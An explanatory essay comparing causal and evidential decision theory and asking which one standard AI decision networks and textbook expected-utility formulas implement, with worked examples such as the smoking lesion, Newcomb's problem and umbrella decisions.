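# Do standard AI decision models follow causal or evidential decision theory?

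## The two theories and the question about AI systems

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure of their outcomes. Its central rule is that the agent should pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Artificial intelligence (AI) textbooks apply the same rule to machines. Since the 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what an action causes, while evidential decision theory (EDT) also counts what the action indicates but does not cause. The two theories pick the same action in most everyday decisions, but they can disagree when the action and the outcome share a common cause, or when somebody has predicted the action. Writers on AI have made opposite claims about which theory AI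 systems follow.

### Expected utility, read two ways

The course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she does not study, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

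In general, for an action a and possible outcomes o, each with a utility U(o):

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

The dispute is about the word "if". Paul Weirich's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*, starts from a formula with this neutral "if" and then asks how to interpret it. Probability theory has an answer ready in the conditional probability P(o | a), which equals P(o and a) divided by P(a). Among all the cases in which the agent does a, it is the share in which o also holds. EDT uses this probability:

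EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The result measures how good the news would be if the agent learned that it was going to do a. CDT uses the probability of o when something sets the action to a from outside, cutting it off from whatever usually leads to it. The notation for this is do(a):

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Both formulas give the student the same answer if studying causes the whole gap between 90% and 20%. But if diligent people study more and also pass more often for other reasons, such as having listened in class, then part of the gap is a sign of diligence, and studying for an evening won't improve her chances by that part. EDT counts the whole gap in favor of studying, while CDT counts only the part that studying causes.

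EDT is simpler in that it needs no notion of cause, which some philosophers think is too obscure to base a theory of rationality on. But it needs each action to have a nonzero probability, because P(o | a) is undefined when P(a) is zero. This requirement is awkward for software. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic program in a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action the program will not take. CDT does not divide by P(a), but it needs a source of causal knowledge.

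### Bayesian networks and the cutting of arrows

That knowledge usually comes as a graph. A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows between them that never form a loop, and a table of probabilities for each variable. The table gives the probability of each value of the variable, given the values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete combination of values.

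Under this definition, the arrows only have to represent the pattern of dependence and independence correctly; they need not be causal. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) calls the graph a causal Bayesian network if every arrow also represents a causal dependence. The paper treats the rival decision theories as algorithms that use the same expected-utility calculation but modify the network differently beforehand.

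The standard small example is the smoking lesion. In the 1950s, when the link between smoking and cancer became widely known, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. Philosophers took over the suggestion as a thought experiment, and the dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists it as "Fisher's smoking gene problem". In the usual version a lesion makes people likely to smoke and also likely to get cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The network has three nodes:

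```
As the world is:       Smoke <-- Lesion --> Cancer
After do(Smoke=yes):   Smoke     Lesion --> Cancer
```

The tables for the upper graph multiply out to

P(lesion, smoke, cancer) = P(lesion) × P(smoke | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

Conditioning on smoking leaves this graph as it is. Somebody who learns that a person smokes should think it more likely that the person has the lesion, and therefore more likely that the person will get cancer. The inference runs backwards along the arrow from Lesion to Smoke, then forwards along the arrow from Lesion to Cancer.

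The do operation deletes every arrow into Smoke and then fixes Smoke at "yes". This removes the factor P(smoke | lesion) from the formula and leaves the other two factors unchanged. With the arrow from the lesion gone, smoking carries no information about the lesion, so the probability of cancer doesn't change. The operation keeps arrows *out of* Smoke, so if smoking did cause cancer, the arrow from Smoke to Cancer would remain and CDT would count the harm in full. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) works through the same operation with a gene in place of the lesion.

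### The smoking lesion in numbers

Say that 20% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those who do not, 20% smoke and 1% get cancer. Smoking is worth +10 to the agent and cancer −1,000. In a population of 10,000 the expected counts are as follows:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Without the lesion | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8,000 |
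| Total | 3,200 | 6,800 | 10,000 |
| Cancer cases | 816 | 264 | 1,080 |
| Cancer rate | 25.5% | 3.9% | 10.8% |

An EDT agent uses the separate cancer rates for smokers and non-smokers. These rates differ because half of all smokers have the lesion, compared with about 6% of non-smokers.

EDT, smoke: 10 − 0.255 × 1,000 = −245

EDT, abstain: 0 − 0.0388 × 1,000 ≈ −39

So the EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent uses the cancer rate for the whole population, because setting Smoke from outside changes neither the 20% probability of the lesion nor the 10.8% probability of cancer.

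CDT, smoke: 10 − 0.108 × 1,000 = −98

CDT, abstain: 0 − 0.108 × 1,000 = −108

The CDT agent smokes. It rates smoking above not smoking by the 10 points that the pleasure is worth, and it would smoke for any positive amount. The EDT agent would smoke only if the pleasure were worth more than about 216 points, enough to outweigh the bad news.

If there is no lesion and smoking itself causes the difference between the two cancer rates, 25.5% and 3.9%, the EDT scores stay the same. The CDT scores become −245 for smoking and −39 for abstaining, so both agents abstain. The EDT calculation therefore needs only the joint frequencies of the action and the outcome, while the CDT calculation also depends on the causal graph behind them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* objects to EDT on this basis, because an agent that abstains in the lesion story gives up a pleasure to avoid a piece of evidence,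 without changing its chance of cancer.

The EDT figures also rest on the assumption that the agent is a random member of the population, with no evidence about whether it has the lesion until it acts. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), following the philosopher Arif Ahmed, notes that an agent that could feel the urge to smoke before choosing would not be in a real smoking lesion case.

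### Newcomb's problem

The dispute began with a case involving a predictor. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and a transparent box holds $1,000. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. Its forecasts are 99% accurate for either choice, and the agent knows all this.

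Under EDT the choice is evidence about what is in the box:

EDT, one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EDT, both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent takes one box. Under CDT the choice changes nothing about the contents, so the chance that the opaque box is full is some fixed number q, the same for either action:

CDT, one box: q × $1,000,000

CDT, both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

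Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever q is. The CDT agent does not even need to estimate how likely the million is.

The two theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor's accuracy is p, EDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000p and two-boxing at 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, so it favors one-boxing when p is above 50.05%. The threshold is low because the possible prize in the opaque box is so much larger than the sum in the transparent box.

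For EDT and CDT, Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion. An earlier state of the agent leads both to its choice and, through the prediction, to the contents of the box. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses the same model of the EDT agent for both problems, changing only the labels, and does the same for the CDT agent. Each theory's verdict carries over too. People's intuitions carry over less neatly. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses the smoking lesion as its running example because it is relatively uncontroversial, and calls Newcomb's problem far more controversial.

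The argument for one-boxing is that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. If the only aim is money, two-boxing seems hard to defend. Two-boxers answer that one-boxers are rich because the predictor gave them a full box, and that any of them could have had another $1,000 by taking both. They also ask us to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. Since the agent already knows what the advice would be, it seems to have no reason to wait for it before taking both.

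I don't think more arithmetic would decide between these arguments, since both sides accept the figures.

Evidential decision theory judges a choice by how people who choose that way tend to fare, while causal decision theory judges it by what the choice itself causes, given what is already fixed.

### Who set out the two theories

Richard Jeffrey set out the classic version of EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which uses no causal notions. Robert Nozick first published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing EDT's conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, "if I were to do a, then o would happen". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed that proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1976). They distinguished the news value of an act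 from its efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants, and argued that a rational agent maximises efficacy.

Lewis's own version, published in 1981, does not use counterfactual probabilities. The agent lists the ways that what it cares about might depend on its action, scores the action under each, and averages the scores, weighted by its current probabilities. On the lesion figures, smoking scores 10 − 500 = −490 for an agent with the lesion and 10 − 10 = 0 for an agent without it. The average is 0.2 × (−490) + 0.8 × 0 = −98, the same result as cutting the arrow. The do notation came later, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions of CDT agree whenever a case meets their background assumptions, and CDT is the prevailing view among those who distinguish the two theories.

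Many writers do not distinguish the two theories. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), for example, analyses only problems in which the agent's options do not change the probabilities of the states. CDT and EDT give the same recommendations in these problems, so readers of such a book may not learn which theory its formula expresses.

### Two opposed claims about AI

In Minding Our Way's *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that narrow AI systems which weigh their options by causal counterfactuals are "implicitly acting like they use causal decision theory". A narrow system here is software that makes one kind of decision, such as which treatment, route or advertisement to choose. He thinks CDT is broken, partly because a CDT agent refuses to cooperate with an exact copy of itself.

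In the procedure his essay describes, the program finds the node for its own action in a causal graph, overwrites that node with a function that always returns one particular action, computes the expected payoff, and repeats this for every action. In his example, a person is deciding whether to have palm surgery, because a fortune teller can reliably read people's destinies from their palms. A good destiny pays $100 and a bad one $10, the two are equally likely, and surgery costs $10. Overwriting the action node gives an expected payoff of $45 for surgery and $55 for leaving the palm alone.

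An EDT agent with the same graph would get the same two numbers. No arrow runs into the surgery node, so CDT has no arrow to cut, and conditioning on surgery does not change the probabilities for destiny. The mistake that Soares warns against comes from conditioning on a good fortune, as if a fortune produced by surgery were as strong evidence about destiny as a natural one. His example therefore shows how a CDT program computes its answer, but one could not tell from the answer alone that the program follows CDT.

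The blog version of the claim is also close to true by definition, since it covers only systems that already reason by causal counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein go further, writing that many modern narrow AI systems implicitly use CDT in the form of decision networks, which are Bayesian networks with added nodes for decisions and utilities. They cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. This claim covers a whole formalism and could be false, depending on what the arrows in those networks mean and how the solving procedure treats the decision node.

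In a comment on *Found Paper*, a LessWrong forum post by the gears to ascension (2023), jacob_cannell made the opposite claim, that "EDT is just assumed" in mainstream machine learning and reinforcement learning. He added that Bayesian decision theory is simply EDT, and that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, uses it too. To support this, he wrote out the sum of P(O | A) × U(O) over outcomes and said that the value of an action could not be anything else. He also accepted that if a gene causes both the urge to smoke and cancer, choosing to smoke is evidence of having the gene.

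His argument depends largely on the notation. A vertical bar means conditioning in probability theory, but a programmer can take the numbers from a randomised experiment, in which case they are the probabilities that CDT uses. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes a related difficulty. A framework that takes the probability of each observation under each action as an input cannot properly express Newcomb's problem, because it is unclear which probabilities to put in.

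In the same thread, the gears to ascension suspected that jacob_cannell had in mind a mixture of CDT and EDT that varies with how much experience the agent has of a situation, and added that decision theories are exact models, whereas learning systems approximate. That is plausible, though nobody in the exchange tested a system. Much of the thread was instead about whether EDT gives good advice, and included a blackmail case against it. Whether a theory is right is a separate question from whether a given piece of software follows it, and designers can easily build a system that follows a theory they would reject.

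Both claims can be correct about the same system as long as its action and the outcome have no common cause and nobody has predicted what it will do. They conflict in a case like the lesion. If a system has those figures and no further evidence about itself, it is following EDT if it scores smoking at −245 and CDT if it scores smoking at −98.

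## Reading the expected-utility formula in a textbook

Soares and Fallenstein cited Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook when they wrote that AI systems implicitly use CDT. The textbook formula also looks much like the sum that jacob_cannell wrote out as proof that they use EDT. Four questions help to show how much a book's wording can decide:

1. What stands to the right of the conditioning bar? It may be the action, the agent's evidence, both, or a special term such as Do(A).
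2. Does the action itself have a probability? If it has none, P(o | a) cannot be the ratio of P(o and a) to P(a), which is the probability that EDT uses.
3. May the states, meaning the things the agent is uncertain about, depend on the action? If the action neither affects nor indicates them, the two theories give the same answer.
4. What do the authors say their arrows mean? An arrow may stand for causation or only for probabilistic dependence.

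### Savage and Jeffrey

Textbook formulas combine features of two older ones. In Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*, an act f assigns a consequence f(s) to every possible state s of the world, and the agent has probabilities for the states only:

Savage: EU(f) = Σ P(s) × U(f(s))

This formula has no conditioning bar. Acts have no probability, and a state is equally probable whichever act the agent is considering. Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision*, treated acts and states alike as propositions and gave the agent one probability function for all of them:

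Jeffrey: EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s and a)

An agent in Jeffrey's decision theory can assign probabilities to its own acts, and a state can be more probable given one act than given another.

The two formulas agree on a problem in Poole and Mackworth's *Sequential Decisions* (2023), a section of their AI textbook. The chance of rain is 30%. Taking an umbrella has a utility of 20 if the weather is dry and 70 if it rains, while leaving it at home has a utility of 100 if the weather is dry and 0 if it rains. Without a forecast, the expected utility of taking it is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 35, and that of leaving it is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. Taking an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it, so P(rain | take it) is also 0.3 and Jeffrey's formula gives the same results.

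The student who is deciding whether to study is harder to fit into Savage's formula. If the states are "pass" and "fail", not studying is worth more in both of them (5 against 1, and −2 against −8), so it wins at any fixed probability of passing. That is bad advice, because studying changes the probability. Jeffrey's formula allows for this directly. A follower of Savage has to describe the states differently:

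| State | Probability | If she studies | If she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pass either way | 20% | 1 | 5 |
| She would pass only if she studied | 70% | 1 | −2 |
| She would fail either way | 10% | −8 | −2 |

Studying scores 0.1 and not studying −0.6, as before. But each state now describes what would happen under each act, so assigning the 70% requires a causal judgement. With states of this kind, Savage's formula gives the same results as CDT.

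A different choice of states can give EDT's results. In Newcomb's problem, if the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", two-boxing comes out $1,000 better, whatever their probabilities. If the states are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", their probabilities are 99% and 1% whichever choice the agent makes, and the expected values are EDT's: $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. A defender of CDT would reject the second pair of states because, once the contents are fixed, the agent's choice determines whether the forecast is right. This objection requires states to be *causally* independent of the act, a condition that Savage's formula does not include.

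### The action to the right of the bar

Lecturers who teach from Russell and Norvig's book have used two notations. *Making Simple Decisions*, a set of course slides from 2005, has

P(Result_i(A) | Do(A), E)

where E is the agent's evidence and Result_i(A) is one of the possible outcomes of action A. Five years later, Zavala (2010), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, wrote

P(Result(a) = s' | a, e)

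The slides don't support the conclusion that the book moved from CDT to EDT by dropping the "Do". In the older formula, Do(A) is another proposition beside the evidence, stating that the agent performs A, and no rule cuts it off from its causes, as one does for Pearl's do(a). Tompits (2024), in *Making Simple Decisions*, uses the newer notation and explains that the a after the bar is the event that the action is executed. Do(A) already meant much the same, so the change looks like an abbreviation. None of the three sets of slides names the edition it follows, so their dates cannot show when the book changed its notation, if it did.

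In both versions, the action appears on each side of the bar. Suppose Result(a) means the state that a would bring about. In Newcomb's problem, P(Result(one box) = $1,000,000 | one box) is 99%, because taking one box is evidence that the box is full. Without the condition, P(Result(one box) = $1,000,000) is q, the probability that the box is full. Keeping the condition gives EDT, and dropping it gives the kind of CDT that Gibbard and Harper proposed. So the formula in the slides is evidential if we read the bar as ordinary conditioning.

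This supports jacob_cannell's reading only modestly, because a lecturer could teach ordinary classroom examples for years without having to choose between conditioning and intervention. In Zavala's own umbrella problem, the chance of rain is 40%. Taking the umbrella is worth −25 in rain and 0 otherwise, and leaving it is worth −100 in rain and 100 otherwise. The expected utility is −10 for taking it and 20 for leaving it, whether the bar in the formula means conditioning or intervention.

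The same authors may also put different things after the bar in different problems. In *Graphical Languages for Specification of Decision Problems*, a chapter of their textbook on Bayesian networks, Jensen and Nielsen analyse a poker player who must fold or call. They weight the results of calling by P(best hand | evidence), with no action after the bar, because calling does not change who holds the best hand. A few pages later, they analyse a farmer choosing a fungicide treatment A. Here they use the weights P(H | A, e), because the treatment affects H, the state of the crop at harvest. The poker formula resembles Savage's and the farming formula resembles Jeffrey's, but Jensen and Nielsen use the same theory for both.

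### Whether the action has a probability

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *One-Off Decisions*, give their decision variables no probability distribution. Their example is a delivery robot that has to choose between a short route past some stairs and a longer, safer one, and also whether to wear protective pads. The chance of an accident is 20% on the short route and 1% on the long one. They write the expected utility of a decision d as the utility "conditioned on the value of the decision":

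E(u | D = d) = Σ u(ω) × P(ω), summing over the possible worlds ω in which D = d

The notation looks like Jeffrey's, but the probabilities work differently. The robot has four combinations of route and padding, and the probabilities of the worlds under *each* combination add up to 1, so the total across all eight worlds is 4. P is therefore four separate distributions, one for each combination, rather than a single distribution over everything that could happen. The first edition's *One-Off Decisions* states explicitly that a conditional probability is defined only when its condition includes a value for every decision variable. The authors' slides for the 2023 edition, *Making Decisions Under Uncertainty*, repeat this restriction. In this system, the probability of an accident is undefined until the route and the padding are specified.

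A robot of this kind assigns no probabilities to its own actions, so it cannot treat its action as evidence in the way a Jeffrey agent does. It also avoids the division by zero that occurs in EDT when an agent gives an action probability zero. These features make the system resemble CDT, but they don't guarantee that it follows CDT. A designer could still fill the four distributions with frequencies from past trips, including any correlation that the choice of route did not cause.

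In her course slides *Maximum Expected Utility*, Koller also starts from a distribution P(X | A) over states X given an action A, so her states may depend on the action. But she gives the action a probability table too. Her instruction for finding the best decision begins "Treat A as random variable with arbitrary CPD", where CPD stands for conditional probability distribution. The table is "arbitrary" because it is a rule for choosing A that the optimisation fills in, not a forecast of what the agent will do.

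Her example is a person deciding whether to found a company. The market is poor with probability 50%, middling with probability 30% and good with probability 20%, and founding pays −7, 5 or 20 respectively. With no further information, founding has an expected value of −3.5 + 1.5 + 4 = 2, and not founding has a value of 0. If the person can see a market survey before deciding, the best rule is to found the company unless the survey gives its worst result. A person who follows this rule founds the company with probability 59%.

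Once the action has a probability, it can serve as evidence about the market. Among people who follow the rule and found a company, the market is good in 0.18/0.59, or about 31%, of cases, compared with 20% overall. Their average payoff is about 5.5, but forcing somebody to found a company regardless of the survey would still be worth only 2 on average. Koller's procedure does not mix up these figures, because it calculates the expected payoff of founding separately for each survey result. The next section covers when conditioning on everything the agent has observed removes the difference between the theories.

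### What the authors say about arrows

Jensen and Nielsen are the most explicit of these authors. Their earlier chapter, *Causal and Bayesian Networks*, uses the usual definition of a Bayesian network, which does not require the arrows to be causal. For decisions, they add the requirement that the impact of an action "can only follow the direction of the causal links".

They illustrate it with wheat that may be genetically resistant to mildew, a fungal disease. Resistance prevents an attack, and an attack harms the crop. A farmer can either observe that there has been no attack or prevent one by spraying. They give no numbers, so say that 30% of fields are resistant and never attacked, and that mildew attacks 60% of the others. The crop is good in 90% of fields without an attack and in 40% of fields with one. The table compares the causal network with a second network that has every arrow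 reversed but represents exactly the same joint probabilities:

| | Field is resistant | Crop is good |
|---|---|---|
| Before observing or spraying | 30% | 69% |
| Farmer observes no attack | 52% | 90% |
| Farmer sprays, causal network | 30% | 90% |
| Farmer sprays, reversed network | 52% | 69% |

An observation gives the same results in both networks, but spraying gives different ones. If the farmer used the reversed network and let the effects of spraying follow its arrows, spraying would appear to change the wheat's genes and have no effect on the harvest. Jensen and Nielsen's rule therefore matches CDT, even though their formula for the farmer, P(H | A, e), uses an ordinary conditioning bar.

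The current fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* also covers this distinction. Its contents list includes a section called "Causal Networks" and names Judea Pearl as a contributing writer. In his draft of that section, in *Probabilistic Reasoning* (2019), Pearl chooses the direction of each arrow by asking which variable responds to which. Smoke responds to fire, so the arrow runs from Fire to Smoke.

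Pearl then uses the do operation to work out the effects of turning on a garden sprinkler. The section contains what an agent needs to apply CDT. But it belongs to the material on probabilistic reasoning, and "Making Simple Decisions" is a separate chapter, so the section's causal network does not establish what the bar means there. Soares and Fallenstein also cannot have had this section in mind in 2014, because Pearl drafted it five years later. Their claim depends on the decision networks in the book.

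Poole and Mackworth place weaker requirements on arrows. In *Sequential Decisions*, an arrow into a decision node shows what information the agent will have when it decides. An arrow into a chance node, which represents an uncertain variable, shows probabilistic dependence, which need not be causal. However, *One-Off Decisions* lists among its basic assumptions that a probability distribution can describe "the effect of each action", and "effect" is a causal word. It seems likely that they intend the causal reading, but their formal definition does not require it.

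### What the wording settles

These textbooks all combine something of Savage with something of Jeffrey:

| | In common with Savage | In common with Jeffrey | Meaning of the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, as taught | Result(a) links an act to its outcome | The act is an event to condition on | Causal in the section on causal networks |
| Koller | The agent needs no forecast of its own act | The action has a probability table, and states may depend on it | No account in her slides |
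| Poole and Mackworth | Decisions have no probability | Outcome probabilities vary with the decision | Probabilistic dependence |
| Jensen and Nielsen | Decisions have no probability table | Outcome probabilities vary with the decision | Causal wherever an action is involved |

In the smoking lesion, the numbers the designer enters can determine whether the system's scores match EDT's or CDT's. Suppose a designer draws Smoke as a decision with an arrow to Cancer and leaves the lesion out of the network. If the designer enters the separate cancer rates for smokers and non-smokers, 25.5% and 3.9%, the system computes EDT's scores. If the designer enters the whole population's rate of 10.8% for both, it computes CDT's. The formula is the same in both cases, and Poole and Mackworth's formal definitions permit either table. Jensen and Nielsen's rule excludes the first table, because smoking does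 not cause cancer in this story. So a textbook identifies a theory if it explicitly states that an action's influence follows causal arrows, provided that the designer obeys that rule. Writing the action after a conditioning bar is not enough to identify one.

The choice of table can matter in ordinary problems. With a 20% chance of an accident on the short route, Poole and Mackworth's robot does best by taking that route with pads, which scores 83, while the long route without pads scores 79.2. If the chance of an accident were above about 26%, the long route would be better. Suppose the 20% came from past trips, and earlier robots had mostly used the short route when the floor was dry. The figure would be a correct conditional probability for those trips, but it could easily be six percentage points too low for a robot sent that way whether or not the floor is dry.

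## Drawing and solving a decision network

The delivery robot's accident figure could mislead because its network had no variable for the state of the floor. A decision network can include this variable and show whether the agent observes it before choosing. The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed these networks and called them "influence diagrams". In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter traces the first full description of the underlying graphs to a 1976 report by Howard, Matheson and three colleagues, and to a later paper by Howard and Matheson.

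### Nodes and arrows

A decision network adds decision nodes and utility nodes to a Bayesian network. The ordinary variables, now called chance nodes, keep their probability tables. A decision node lists the actions open to the agent and has no probability table. A utility node assigns a number to each combination of its parents' values. Most authors draw chance nodes as ovals and decision nodes as rectangles, and many use a diamond for utility.

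As in Poole and Mackworth's networks, an arrow into a chance node shows probabilistic dependence, and an arrow into a decision node, called an information arc, shows what the agent will know when it chooses. An arrow into the utility node means that the agent's utility depends on the parent. The umbrella problem with a weather forecast looks like this:

```
Weather ----> Forecast ----> Umbrella
   |                            |
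   +--------> Utility <---------+
```

The arrow from Forecast to Umbrella is the only information arc. There is no arrow from Weather to Umbrella, so the person has to choose before finding out whether it will rain. Shachter warns against reading an information arc as showing what the decision "depends upon". A person may see a forecast and ignore it, and a good choice also depends on the utilities and the forecast's reliability.

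### The solution procedure

Zhu, in *Decision Networks and Value of Perfect Information*, a set of course slides adapted from a course at Berkeley, solves a network with one decision as follows:

1. Enter the evidence by fixing each observed chance node at its observed value.
2. Set the decision node to one of the available actions.
3. Compute the probabilities of the utility node's parents, given the evidence and that action.
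4. Use these probabilities to average the utilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other action, then choose the action with the highest average.

In Poole and Mackworth's umbrella problem, the chance of rain is 30%, and without a forecast leaving the umbrella at home wins by 70 to 35. Now suppose that the forecast is bad before 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. The overall probability of a bad forecast is

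P(bad) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

and Bayes' rule gives the probability of rain after one:

P(rain | bad) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

The procedure then scores the two actions, with the same utilities as before:

EU(leave | bad) = 0.34 × 100 + 0.66 × 0 ≈ 34

EU(take | bad) = 0.34 × 20 + 0.66 × 70 ≈ 53

The best policy is to take the umbrella after a bad forecast and leave it after a good one. After a good forecast, the chance of rain is only about 5%, and leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 95, compared with 23 for taking it. The policy has an average utility of 77.7, so seeing the forecast is worth 7.7 points to the person.

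In Zhu's slides, an action node cannot have parents and acts "as observed evidence". The program conditions on the action, which resembles EDT, but conditioning on a node with no parents gives no information about earlier events. CDT also has no arrow to cut there, as with the surgery node in Soares's palm-reading example. The umbrella diagram has an arrow into the decision, so it needs a separate argument.

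### Why the two theories agree

Let e be everything the agent has observed, h everything unobserved that bears on the outcome and that the action cannot affect, a the action and o the outcome. The agent follows a policy π(a | e), which gives the probability of each action after each observation. The joint probability is then

P(e, h, a, o) = P(e, h) × π(a | e) × P(o | a, e, h)

The policy has access to e but not to h, so h does not appear in its factor. EDT conditions on the action and the evidence. By the definition of conditional probability,

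P(o | a, e) = Σ P(e, h) π(a | e) P(o | a, e, h) / Σ P(e, h) π(a | e)

where both sums run over the values of h. The factor π(a | e) is the same in every term. It can therefore be taken outside both sums, where it cancels if it is not zero:

P(o | a, e) = Σ P(h | e) × P(o | a, e, h)

CDT deletes the factor π(a | e) before doing anything else, because do(a) cuts the arrows into the action. This leaves P(e, h) × P(o | a, e, h). Conditioning on e then gives

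P(o | do(a), e) = Σ P(h | e) × P(o | a, e, h)

The right-hand sides are identical. CDT and EDT therefore give every action the same score, whatever the utilities.

Counting days shows the cancellation at work. Suppose a person follows the best umbrella policy on nine days out of ten and absent-mindedly does the opposite on the tenth. Over 1,000 days the expected counts are:

| Forecast and action | Rainy days | Dry days | Share with rain |
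|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, takes umbrella | 243 | 126 | 66% |
| Bad, leaves umbrella | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| Good, takes umbrella | 3 | 56 | 5% |
| Good, leaves umbrella | 27 | 504 | 5% |

Once the forecast is known, the action adds no information about rain. A more absent-minded person would have different counts but the same percentages.

The definition of a policy in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain this result. It makes the action a function of the observed variables and a random input that is independent of everything else in the model. Someone who already knows what the agent observed can therefore learn only about the random input from the action. In the umbrella case, that input is the absent-mindedness, which is unrelated to the weather.

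### The conditions of the proof

The agreement depends on four conditions. The most important is that the policy responds only to e, apart from independent randomness. If an unobserved factor h influences both the action and the outcome, the policy becomes π(a | e, h), which varies from term to term in the sums and so doesn't cancel. Hidden common causes, predictors and copies of the agent can all break the agreement, as the next section shows.

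The action must also have no effect on e or h. Otherwise, CDT could not carry P(e, h) over unchanged after setting the action. The table P(o | a, e, h) must also describe what the action does. If a designer fills it with correlations that the action does not produce, the procedure will still run, but it will not compute the probability that CDT requires.

Finally, π(a | e) must be above zero. A person who never slips always takes the umbrella after a bad forecast, so P(rain | leave, bad) is 0 divided by 0. EDT then has no score for leaving the umbrella, while CDT still scores it at 34. Soares and Fallenstein raised this division problem about deterministic programs.

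The solution procedure avoids this problem because it never uses π. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) specifies probability tables for every node except the decisions, which it treats as coming from outside the model. Koller's arbitrary table for the action also works, as long as it gives every action a nonzero probability after every observation, because the proof shows that all such tables lead to the same scores.

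A standard solver therefore computes the CDT score if its tables correctly describe the action's effects. Under the conditions above, this is also the EDT score, so an observer could not tell from the solver's umbrella choices which theory its designer had in mind.

### Leaving out the forecast

The agreement can disappear if the calculation omits part of e. If we add up the rows of the umbrella table by action, it rained on 246 of the 428 days with an umbrella (57%) and on 54 of the 572 days without one (9%). Taking an umbrella is therefore evidence of rain for an onlooker who has not seen the forecast. But handing everybody an umbrella would not change the weather, so P(rain | do(take)) is still 30%.

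With the original utilities, this mistake does not change the choice of somebody who has no forecast. The pooled figures score leaving the umbrella at 91 and taking it at 49, while the correct scores are 70 and 35. If getting caught in the rain without an umbrella were worth −150 instead of 0, the choice would change:

| | Leave umbrella | Take umbrella | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled figures, P(rain \| action) | 76 | 49 | Leave |
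| Setting the action, P(rain \| do(action)) | 25 | 35 | Take |

The best policy for people who can see the forecast is the same with this new utility, so the counts still apply. A program that had no forecast and relied on the pooled figures would leave the umbrella at home, because people who leave theirs at home usually stay dry. They stay dry because most of them have seen a good forecast.

EDT does not require this mistake. If an agent has no access to the forecast, and nothing else connects its choice with the weather, its P(rain | take) is 30%. The 57% figure describes people who had seen a forecast, so applying it to an agent that has not is an error in estimating probabilities from records. An EDT agent that has seen the forecast should condition on it, because EDT requires an agent to use all its evidence.

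Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, a 2010 chapter written in Pearl's honour, give a similar example about income tax. If a person could choose to pay no tax, their income would stay the same and they would have more to spend. Learning that they will pay no tax is worse news, because they may have lost their job. Once their income is known, observing a tax bill of zero implies the same disposable income as setting it to zero. The chapter states the general rule as P(V | Y, x) = P(V | Y, do(x)), where V is what the person values and Y is a set of variables that meets Pearl's "back-door" condition. Roughly, Y must not respond to the intervention on x and must account for any non-causal association between x and V. In the umbrella problem, Y is the forecast.

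### Arrows that do not represent causes

The proof assumes that the action's table describes its effects, but the definition of an influence diagram does not guarantee this. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), Heckerman and Shachter examine how far such a diagram represents causation. Using Savage's acts and states, they call a variable *unresponsive* to a decision if, in each possible state of the world, it has the same value whichever act the agent chooses, and *responsive* otherwise.

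An influence diagram can lack an arrow where there is a causal effect. In one of their examples, a person bets on heads or tails before the toss of a fair coin. Whether the person wins is responsive to the bet, because changing the bet would turn a win into a loss. But the probability of winning is 50% for either bet, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning.

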